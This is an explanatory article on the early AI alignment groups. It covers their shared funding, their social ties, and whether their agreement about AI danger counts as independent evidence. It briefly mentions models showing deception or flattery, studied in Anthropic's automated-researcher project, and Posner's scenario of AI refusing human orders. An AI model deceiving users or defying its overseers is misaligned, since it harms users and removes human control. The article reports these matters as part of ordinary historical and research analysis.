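# Shared funders, forums and staff among the early AI alignment research groups

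## The four research groups and why their independence matters

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Between about 2000 and 2021, while few universities or companies took much interest, four groups did most to shape it: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano and his collaborators, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams inside the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each was a research lineage, a group with a common founder, method and line of students or colleagues, although the company teams fit that description only loosely. The groups disagreed about how to make AI safe but broadly agreed that very capable AI could bring catastrophe. An outsider might reasonably take that agreement as evidence of the danger, and the strength of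 that evidence depends on whether the groups reached the view separately.

### What each group set out to do

MIRI is the oldest of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bourgon (2024), *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes how its strategy changed. The founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. For some years its staff mostly built communities of people interested in the subject. In 2013 they renamed the institute and began full-time technical research on agent foundations, the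 mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoning agent would work and how to make one reliable.

MIRI's researchers looked for a rule that would give sensible probabilities to statements whose truth follows from known facts but hasn't yet been worked out, a problem called logical uncertainty. For example, a computer can in principle calculate the trillionth digit of pi, but it may need to act on a guess before it has done so. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because the digit already follows from information the computer has. The researchers also studied how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself. Little of this work required training an AI system.

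From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy programme, which Nate Soares, then its director, judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed". It now spends most of its effort warning about the dangers of AI. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it went into 2026 with a communications team of about seven people, a governance team working on how to halt the development of superintelligence, and only a small amount of technical alignment research. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's research scientists write that they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Gioino (2026) reported in October, in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that Soares, now MIRI's president, sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

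Christiano's lineage began with essays on alignment that he wrote independently while studying for a doctorate in learning theory. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His approach, called prosaic alignment, is to align AI built with present machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its user wants. This is a modest target, because such a system can still be mistaken or clumsy. The best-known technique from this line of work is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

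ARC's present research aims to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running the model many times and counting failures. If a failure happens once in a billion uses, a million tests will almost certainly miss it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) set out the intended sequence: watch for structure as it forms during training, use that structure to improve the estimate, then train the model until the estimated risk is acceptably small. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple neural networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, but these networks are very different from a trained chatbot. Christiano heads ARC, advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit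 that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published that November, he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

CHAI came out of ordinary academic computer science. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched it at Berkeley in 2016 with seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Its approach is value learning, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. The main tool is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns it. In the inverse version, the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing. This is hard because people are inconsistent. For example, a smoker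 who wants to quit may keep smoking, which wrongly suggests a wish to continue. Open Philanthropy, the centre's main early funder, listed human inconsistency among the topics the centre's researchers might study, along with values that depend on vague terms such as "health".

The company teams had several founders. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI opened in 2015 with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI. Alignment researchers at these companies work mostly by experiment. They take a model, look for ways it misbehaves, change the training and measure again. No one else has had comparable access to the most capable systems, and their employers are also competing to build those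 systems.

Anthropic now runs part of this work without people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a project from the company's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents one fault at a time to fix in another model, such as deception or flattery of the user. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and used the test scores to improve it. The best of the resulting methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. But existing benchmarks can already measure all ten faults tested. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Jacob Coxon, who had done research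 at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible development at both companies. PBS covered his departure in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

### The quarrel over method

The best-known dispute among the groups is over what has to come first. MIRI's researchers held that nobody understood intelligent agents well enough to build a safe one, so the field needed new mathematics. Christiano and the company teams thought that powerful AI might well come from existing machine learning methods before that mathematics was ready, so safety methods had to work on those systems. Russell's group thought the problem was giving a machine a fixed objective at all, and proposed value learning as the remedy.

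A 2016 grant decision documented part of this disagreement. Open Philanthropy was considering whether to support MIRI and asked it for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, examined the work, and eight outside academics also reviewed it. The advisers agreed strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They thought the five results together amounted to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. That may be true, but it also makes the prediction hard to count for or against MIRI. The advisers' focus on deep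 learning now looks well founded, since the powerful systems of 2026 were built that way.

MIRI was no less critical of the other side. Looking back in 2024, Bourgon wrote that most of the field was working on questions that didn't address the core difficulties, or on approaches that assumed those difficulties away. He included MIRI among those who had made little progress.

The reviewers disagreed with MIRI about how to address the risks from advanced AI, but they already accepted that the risks needed addressing. Open Philanthropy's staff called these risks "an outstanding cause" in the same document in which they doubted MIRI's research, and their advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early and in detail. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most hopeful about MIRI's work.

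The four methods are not fixed, and the divisions between them have also blurred. ARC, founded by the leading advocate of working with present methods, now develops new mathematics for analysing neural networks. MIRI has largely left the theoretical work, and a commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) complained that its former agent-foundations researchers still had no institutional home. Researchers from cryptography and other fields have started the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to look for formal definitions of safety and for designs with guarantees that people can analyse before deploying a system.

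### The movement, the donor and the institutes

Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy also recur in the history of all four groups. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good, and much of the early money for alignment came from people within it. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It made AI risk a priority in 2016 and has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

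The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Before it closed in 2024, the institute supplied many of the field's arguments, most famously in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, gave grants and organised conferences. It is still active in 2026, and its projects include a regular safety index of AI companies.

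These bodies did not stand at arm's length from the researchers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and outside mainstream academia. Nearly a decade later a MIRI employee, replying to a sceptical donor under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, explained that the institute still appealed for money on an effective altruist website partly because effective altruism, AI safety and the rationality community "share so much history". (The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, a website with its roots in Yudkowsky's blog posts.)

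### Money, social ties and the origin of beliefs

The four groups' agreement about the danger of AI is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. If four laboratories report the same weight for a stone, but three copied the figure from the first, the stone has been weighed only once. The alignment groups disagree about method, which gives them every reason to find fault with one another and makes their agreement about danger look impressive. But they could have taken the belief from a common source and diverged only later, over what to do about it. Their agreement would then be closer to a single finding, though it could still be correct.

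The groups could be independent in at least three senses. They could have had different donors, they could have had separate workplaces, meetings, websites and friendships, or each could have concluded that AI is dangerous even if the others had never existed. The third sense is the one that matters for the evidence. Funding and social ties are usually better documented than the origins of beliefs, but they are only clues to those origins and can make the groups look more or less independent than they were.

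CHAI was not financially independent. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. But Open Philanthropy chose Russell because he already seemed more focused on AI risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic its staff knew of, so the grant cannot have created his concern. The grant did help determine which views got a research centre. This is a subtler problem, because a donor that funds people who already share its worries will end up surrounded by people who agree with it, even if it has persuaded none of them.

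Grantees could also influence their funders' beliefs, which a chart of payments would not show. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that years of informal conversation with MIRI's staff had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus. So when the two organisations agreed, Open Philanthropy's judgement had come partly from MIRI.

Social ties are just as ambiguous. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and he and its researchers knew each other's arguments well, but he did not simply adopt its opinions, and their disagreements were large. Talking to Filan in 2021, he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Christiano estimated that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation,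 at a time when MIRI already regarded human extinction as the likely result of rushing ahead.

Even so, Christiano said in the same conversation that his view of a short transition was unusual in the world at large but fairly common among effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers. The belief might have spread in these circles because people trusted their colleagues without checking the reasons. It might equally have spread because people there encountered a good argument for it. Christiano offered one such argument. He said that the cost of a given level of AI performance halves in roughly a year, and that once AI systems do the work of researchers, halving their cost is much like doubling the workforce. Anyone can examine that reasoning without knowing people in the field, but knowing who someone's friends are doesn't show whether that person examined it.

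At least one case looks like a separate origin. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. A 2013 MIRI blog post, quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, described his analysis as apparently independent of the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition" that by then dominated the subject, though consistent with its basic points. His analysis looked independent partly because he worried that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species", which was not how Bostrom and Yudkowsky described the danger. If he had borrowed their conclusion, he would probably have borrowed their reasons too.

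## How much agreement is worth when judges share a source

Posner's unusual reasons made it fairly easy to treat him as a separate witness. Most cases are harder, because people share only some of their sources. Statisticians can put a number on this. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources.

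### The effective number of sources

Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity and are equally prone to error. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always make the same mistake. In this simple case:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula is based on how errors cancel in an average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of n independent judges has 1/n of the variance (the typical squared error) of a single judge. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of that variance. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate.

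Four groups with unrelated errors are worth four independent judges. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth 4/2.5, or 1.6, and at ρ = 0.8 they are worth 4/3.4, or about 1.2. The effective number never rises above 1/ρ, however large n becomes, so at ρ = 0.5 even a hundred judges are worth only 1.98 independent ones. A fifth alignment group with the same background as the first four would therefore add very little.

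ρ has to describe errors rather than opinions, because good judges often agree simply by both being right. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett gives the example of two students who each answer five out of every six logic questions correctly. They must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if neither has looked at the other's paper. Measuring ρ would require many questions with known answers, to see whether the judges tend to miss the same ones. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so any value of ρ for the four groups is a guess. The formula also uses the same correlation for every pair of judges, but two groups that exchanged staff probably share more errors than two that only met at conferences.

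### What this does to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a shared source can matter. An outsider whose prior, the probability they give the danger before hearing from any of the groups, is 10% starts at odds of 1 to 9. If each group is three times as likely to report danger when it is real as when it is not, each report triples those odds.

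The outsider hears the same four reports in each of three cases. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 81:9, which is a probability of 90%. If three repeat a single source and only the fourth is separate, the outsider has two pieces of evidence, and the odds are 9:9, or 50%. If all four repeat one source, the odds are 3:9, or 25%.

When the judges' errors are partly correlated, their agreement is worth less than if the errors were independent and more than if they were identical. If the errors follow a bell curve, the tripling applies as many times as the effective number of independent judges.

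| Correlation between errors (ρ) | What four judges are worth | Limit for any number of judges | Probability after four reports, from a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | none | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Even a small correlation removes much of the value of agreement. A correlation of 0.2, which would be low for people who read the same books, lowers the probability from 90% to 63%. But a single source can still be strong evidence. If each report multiplied the odds by ten, one source repeated four times would still raise the outsider's probability from 10% to 53%.

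People rarely repeat a source perfectly, so a second report from the same source still adds a little information. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes two friends who predict a storm from weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time, but who may misreport what they heard. The first friend's report raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard different forecasts, and to 76% if they heard the same one. A second report of the same forecast helps confirm what the forecast was but can't correct it, so the probability can't rise above 80% however many more friends repeat it.

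### Followers, checkers and copiers

Philosophers have debated whether a person who takes a belief from someone else adds any evidence for it. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a layperson who sees experts disagree and is tempted to side with the larger group. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers as further witnesses would be a mistake, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

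Goldman proved the point with Bayes' rule. Let X be the leader, Y the second believer and H the claim. Learning that both believe H multiplies the odds on H by:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The first fraction is the value of X's opinion and the second is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1/1 and changes nothing. If Y has an 80% chance of agreeing with X whether or not H is true, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman described two ways this could happen. Y could reach the belief without X, for example through a separate experiment. Or Y could listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X had missed, and find that the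 objections fail. The second way matters a great deal in a small field, where people tend to hear arguments from one another.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he argued that a forecaster's followers can be poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If many sensible people rely on a forecaster because they know the forecaster's record, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is good. Coady offered only a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side, and he thought that economists' work on information cascades showed what was right in Goldman's view. In a cascade, each person sensibly copies earlier choices, and eventually new choices add no information. His meteorologist example is also hard to apply to AI risk,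 because weather forecasters add to their record every day, while people who predict an AI catastrophe do not yet have a comparable record to be judged on.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the idea that a dependent belief counts for nothing. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before writing it down, the answer has passed a test that an unchecked one has not. Even if he only considers whether Beth is good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. Lackey accepted that a Chad who parrots Beth adds nothing, but she thought this was because he is an irrational judge, and saw no need for a special rule about dependence.

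Barnett argues that agreement counts to the extent that an observer could not have been sure of it beforehand. If Chad appears to check Beth's answers but never changes one, his agreement is worthless. If he instead corrects half of her mistakes and never spoils a right answer, his agreement is evidence. When Beth is right five times in six, her answer alone deserves 83% confidence, and Chad's agreement raises that to 91%. Agreement from a second student of equal ability who worked independently would have raised it to 96%. So Lackey is right that a person who checks a borrowed argument adds evidence, and the amount depends on how likely that person was to reject a bad one. An alignment researcher's agreement with somebody else's essay therefore adds little if a worse essay would have been just as persuasive.

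Barnett's account also covers people who have never met. He imagines millions of people who use the same rule of thumb, which is right 90% of the time, to tell male chickens from female ones. If none of them can misapply it, their unanimous verdict on a chicken deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's verdict, even if they all discovered the rule separately. Two alignment groups with no donor, friend or website in common could likewise make the same mistake if they reasoned the same way.

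### Four causes of a shared belief

Agreement alone doesn't show where a belief came from. Pilditch and colleagues make this point with two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results, had the same training or talked to each other, and any of these can produce the same agreement. Differences between these causes show up only when something changes, for example when the laboratory reports that the test was faulty.

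One of the four main possible causes of agreement among the alignment groups is that they all saw the same good evidence. If so, competent outsiders who examine it should tend to agree too, whoever their friends are, and opinions inside the groups should change when the evidence changes. An outsider then learns little from counting the groups but can examine the evidence directly, and it may be strong.

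People in different groups may instead have accepted the same argument without testing it. If so, we would expect them to give the same reasons, often with the same examples, and to leave the same step undefended. The belief would appear in each group soon after its members encountered the argument, and would not depend on any prediction that could have failed. A capable outside critic might raise an objection that nobody in the groups had answered.

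Deference means believing something because a trusted person believes it, without checking the reasons. People who defer will often be more confident than their own reasons justify, and when pressed for reasons, will often name a person. Their estimates should cluster around those of a few respected figures and shift when those figures change their minds, even without a new argument. Deference is especially hard to correct for in a community where everyone talks to each other. A researcher may hear the same opinion from three colleagues without knowing that all three got it from a fourth, and so count one opinion as three.

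The last cause is selection, in which people join a field because they already hold its beliefs. This can produce complete agreement even if nobody copied anybody. Suppose 1,000 people consider an argument separately, 100 find it convincing, and those 100 become the field. Its members all agree, but they would also all agree if 900 of the 1,000 had been convinced, so a poll of the field can't show how persuasive the argument was. If selection explains the agreement, members' biographies should show that most held the belief before they joined, and that those who came to doubt it tended to leave. The belief should also be more common in the field than among equally expert people who work on something else, which is why surveys of outside researchers matter.

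These causes can easily combine. A student might read a good argument, test half of it, trust a supervisor on the rest, and then get a job because of the opinion they formed.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

The alignment groups criticised one another freely, which counts in their favour. Goldman thought that a layperson who expects scientists to be critical of each other's views may presume that they are at least partly independent. Christiano was clearly not a blind follower of MIRI. But Barnett points out that a person can be independent in one opinion and not in another. A student can copy one answer and work out the next, so Christiano's independence about method doesn't show that he formed his views about danger independently.

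Judges in a group can also argue with each other and still miss the group's biggest mistake, for a mathematical reason. Each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a private part. When two judges compare their estimates, the shared part cancels, leaving only the difference between their private errors. If four shopkeepers set their scales with the same kilogram weight, which is really 50 grams too light, their readings may differ by a gram or two, and they may argue over whose scale is best. But they can't discover the missing 50 grams by comparing scales, only by using a weight from somewhere else. Averaging fails for the same reason. It removes the private errors but leaves the shared one, so the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ.

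Yudkowsky and Christiano could disagree about how fast AI would advance and still share a false assumption about what very capable AI would do. Shared incentives may also cause common errors. Goldman noted that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to improve its chances of funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. He cited a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

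Different methods could in principle protect against this. Barnett shows that if two reliable people have different weak spots, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is worth more than agreement between two independent judges. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, similarly argues that a group with a wider range of relevant skills is less likely to accept a false claim, because someone is more likely to notice the flaw. He compares three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with a panel that combines one of them with an experimental economist and a sociologist. Experts with the same training and teachers will probably offer similar views, even if each forms them freely.

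The alignment groups had a range of skills, from mathematical logic to training large models. That range makes their agreement about danger stronger evidence only if they used those skills to examine the danger, and much of their work was on remedies instead. MIRI, for example, took up the problem about a decade before it began full-time work on agent foundations, so that mathematical work can't be what first persuaded the group of the danger.

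## Grants and who decided them

Groups that used different methods could still make the same mistake if they shared a donor, for example one that paid only for research based on its own view of the danger. The grants are fairly easy to trace because the largest donors published the amounts and often their reasons.

### The 2015 grant round

Elon Musk paid for most of the first large round of alignment grants. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute set aside $6 million of this for the first round and invited proposals. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million.

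According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grantmaker's program officer Howie Lempel read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. Open Philanthropy decided that $6 million would leave promising proposals without money, and added $1,186,000. Its staff also attended the June meeting where the institute's review panel chose the winners, and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on how much Open Philanthropy gave.

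The Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, lists 37 awards totalling about $6.7 million. Russell received $342,727 for work on value alignment. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for a project on aligning superintelligence with human interests, and Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project then based at MIRI. Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study human oversight of AI. By far the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy.

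How much of the money stayed among people who already knew each other depends on whom one counts:

| Who is counted | Total | Share of listed awards |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, MIRI (both awards) and Christiano | $692,037 | 10% |
| Also Bostrom's centre, Owain Evans at Oxford and Owen Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism | $2,538,919 | 38% |
| Also Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which MIRI helped to start, and Jacob Steinhardt, who soon became an Open Philanthropy adviser | $2,738,726 | 41% |
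| Also Michael Wellman and Bart Selman, who joined Russell's centre in 2016, and Ramana Kumar, who wrote a paper with Fallenstein | $3,000,426 | 45% |

Bostrom's centre accounts for most of the difference between 10% and 38%. Even by the widest count, more than half the money went to other people, most of them academics in established fields. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova received $275,000 for work on ethical principles in collective decisions, and Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 for work on detecting when AI systems fail. Other winners studied autonomous weapons, the economics of automation and the security of machine learning.

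Open Philanthropy wanted this breadth because its staff thought it was too early to know which research would matter. They judged that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety field, but they noticed that the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technology behind today's most capable systems. The institute had told finalists that small budgets were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading universities dropped out between rounds, possibly for that reason.

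The organisers and applicants often knew each other. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the round, was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five applicants had worked for or been associates of that institute, and that its own staff had friends and former colleagues among the winners. These ties made the round a less independent test of the Oxford researchers' ideas than a competition among strangers would have been, though they don't show that the panel chose badly.

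### Open Philanthropy's grants to the groups

Open Philanthropy soon made much larger grants of its own. The table sets them beside the recipient's other income, where a figure is available.

| Recipient and year | Grant | Other income |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $1.6–2 million expected in 2016 |
| CHAI, 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Russell's own research grants, about $2.1 million in total |
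| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | Musk's founding gift of roughly $40 million, and other donors |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | About half of MIRI's budget |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | – |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | About 40% of MIRI's budget |
| CHAI, 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | – |
| ARC, March 2022 | $265,000 | – |
| ARC, November 2022 | $1.25 million over two years | – |

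These grants add up to $63.6 million, and OpenAI received almost half of it.

When CHAI opened, it depended on Open Philanthropy more than the other groups did. Open Philanthropy listed Russell's other funding as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity). He had already committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was intense and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result. Its staff gave the centre a 50% chance of both spending at least $2 million a year within two years and earning a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers.

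Open Philanthropy gave a further $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a notice from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, puts the renewal of the centre's own grant at more than twice the original amount.

OpenAI asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) instead offered general support that included a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from what the money would fund, and it was comfortable with the amount because OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) gives a rough idea of that income by putting a recent $160 million grant at about four times what Musk gave OpenAI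 at its launch. By the time of the 2017 grant, Amodei and Christiano were working at OpenAI and also advising Open Philanthropy.

A grant of this size can distort estimates of the whole field's funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events and grants, puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding at $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. About 70% of the 2017 figure was the OpenAI grant, which also paid for research unrelated to safety.

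Google funded DeepMind after 2014, so DeepMind did not need a donor of this kind. Its safety researchers were company employees, and their work depended on the company's priorities rather than on whether a foundation renewed a grant.

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), received its grants too late to have shaped his early views. Open Philanthropy first gave ARC $265,000, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists the second grant as $1.25 million. By then he had been writing about alignment for about a decade.

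### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

Open Philanthropy reviewed its first grant to MIRI with unusual care, although the grant was small. MIRI's work did not fit neatly into any academic field, and few people had the background to judge it, so in 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff organised a review in several stages.

MIRI began by submitting five papers or results from the previous eighteen months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to find out what an additional researcher might contribute. This also reduced a conflict of interest, because some of MIRI's older work might have involved Christiano, who would be one of the judges.

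Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student, none publicly named, also served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on a method called logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Dewey, who had by then joined Open Philanthropy, heard it in person and reviewed it themselves. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

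Most reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar; its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of another paper varied widely. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might support. It turned down a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

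Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend giving MIRI any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000, partly because they might have misjudged the research. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when hardly anyone else did, and Christiano was more hopeful about its work than the other advisers were. MIRI also thought catastrophic accidents were more likely, and general safety measures harder to build, than most researchers did. The staff valued this difference because they wanted some researchers to concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail.

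Other reasons for the grant had less to do with intellectual variety. MIRI had helped start two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, and the grant was partly meant to pay MIRI for the great deal of time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI shared its values, especially on effective altruism. But it had serious complaints too, and believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid to be associated with it.

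The advisers were real critics of MIRI, but they belonged to the same small community. Christiano and Steinhardt had both won awards in the 2015 round, and Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications. The academics were less close to that community, but Open Philanthropy asked them how much progress MIRI had made, not whether advanced AI was likely to be dangerous. The review was therefore a fairly demanding test of MIRI's mathematics, but a much weaker test of the belief about AI's dangers that had led MIRI to do that work.

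### Why the grants grew

In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI thoroughly in about two years and to want a stronger case before continuing its support. Instead, in October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support.

Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to one very favourable review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Nobody with comparable credentials had previously been so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants to other groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

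Open Philanthropy's advisers had not changed their minds, and on balance their views still left it sceptical of the research. But it was now more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different the work was from everything else in the field.

The grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had accepted MIRI's theory, because a donor can sensibly fund research that it expects to fail. A project with a one in twenty chance of success returns five times its cost on average if success would be worth a hundred times the cost. The favourable review is also weak support for such an increase. It was one opinion, from a person already interested in AI safety, and a funder that keeps consulting people about a project will probably find an enthusiast eventually.

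For the next grant, a Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount instead, by combining its members' judgements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The committee also set the amount of the following grant, in 2020. Both times, Open Philanthropy said its view of the arguments for and against MIRI had changed little, although the annual sum grew considerably.

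MIRI (2020) calculated that this money and the rest of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy generally preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's funding, partly to protect the organisation's independence. Ten months after the award, Soares judged that MIRI's main research programme had largely failed.

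Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, contributed $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the rest, but Open Philanthropy ended the partnership and found the money elsewhere, according to a later correction in MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

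MIRI had other wealthy supporters, many of whom had made their money in cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports a gift of $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor, MIRI's largest donation at the time. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, by April 2026 Open Philanthropy had given $15.9 million, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin $5.4 million, and the investor Peter Thiel's foundation $1.6 million. That list leaves out donors who did not want recognition. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, as its first major contributor. MIRI could probably have survived without Open Philanthropy, though with a smaller staff.

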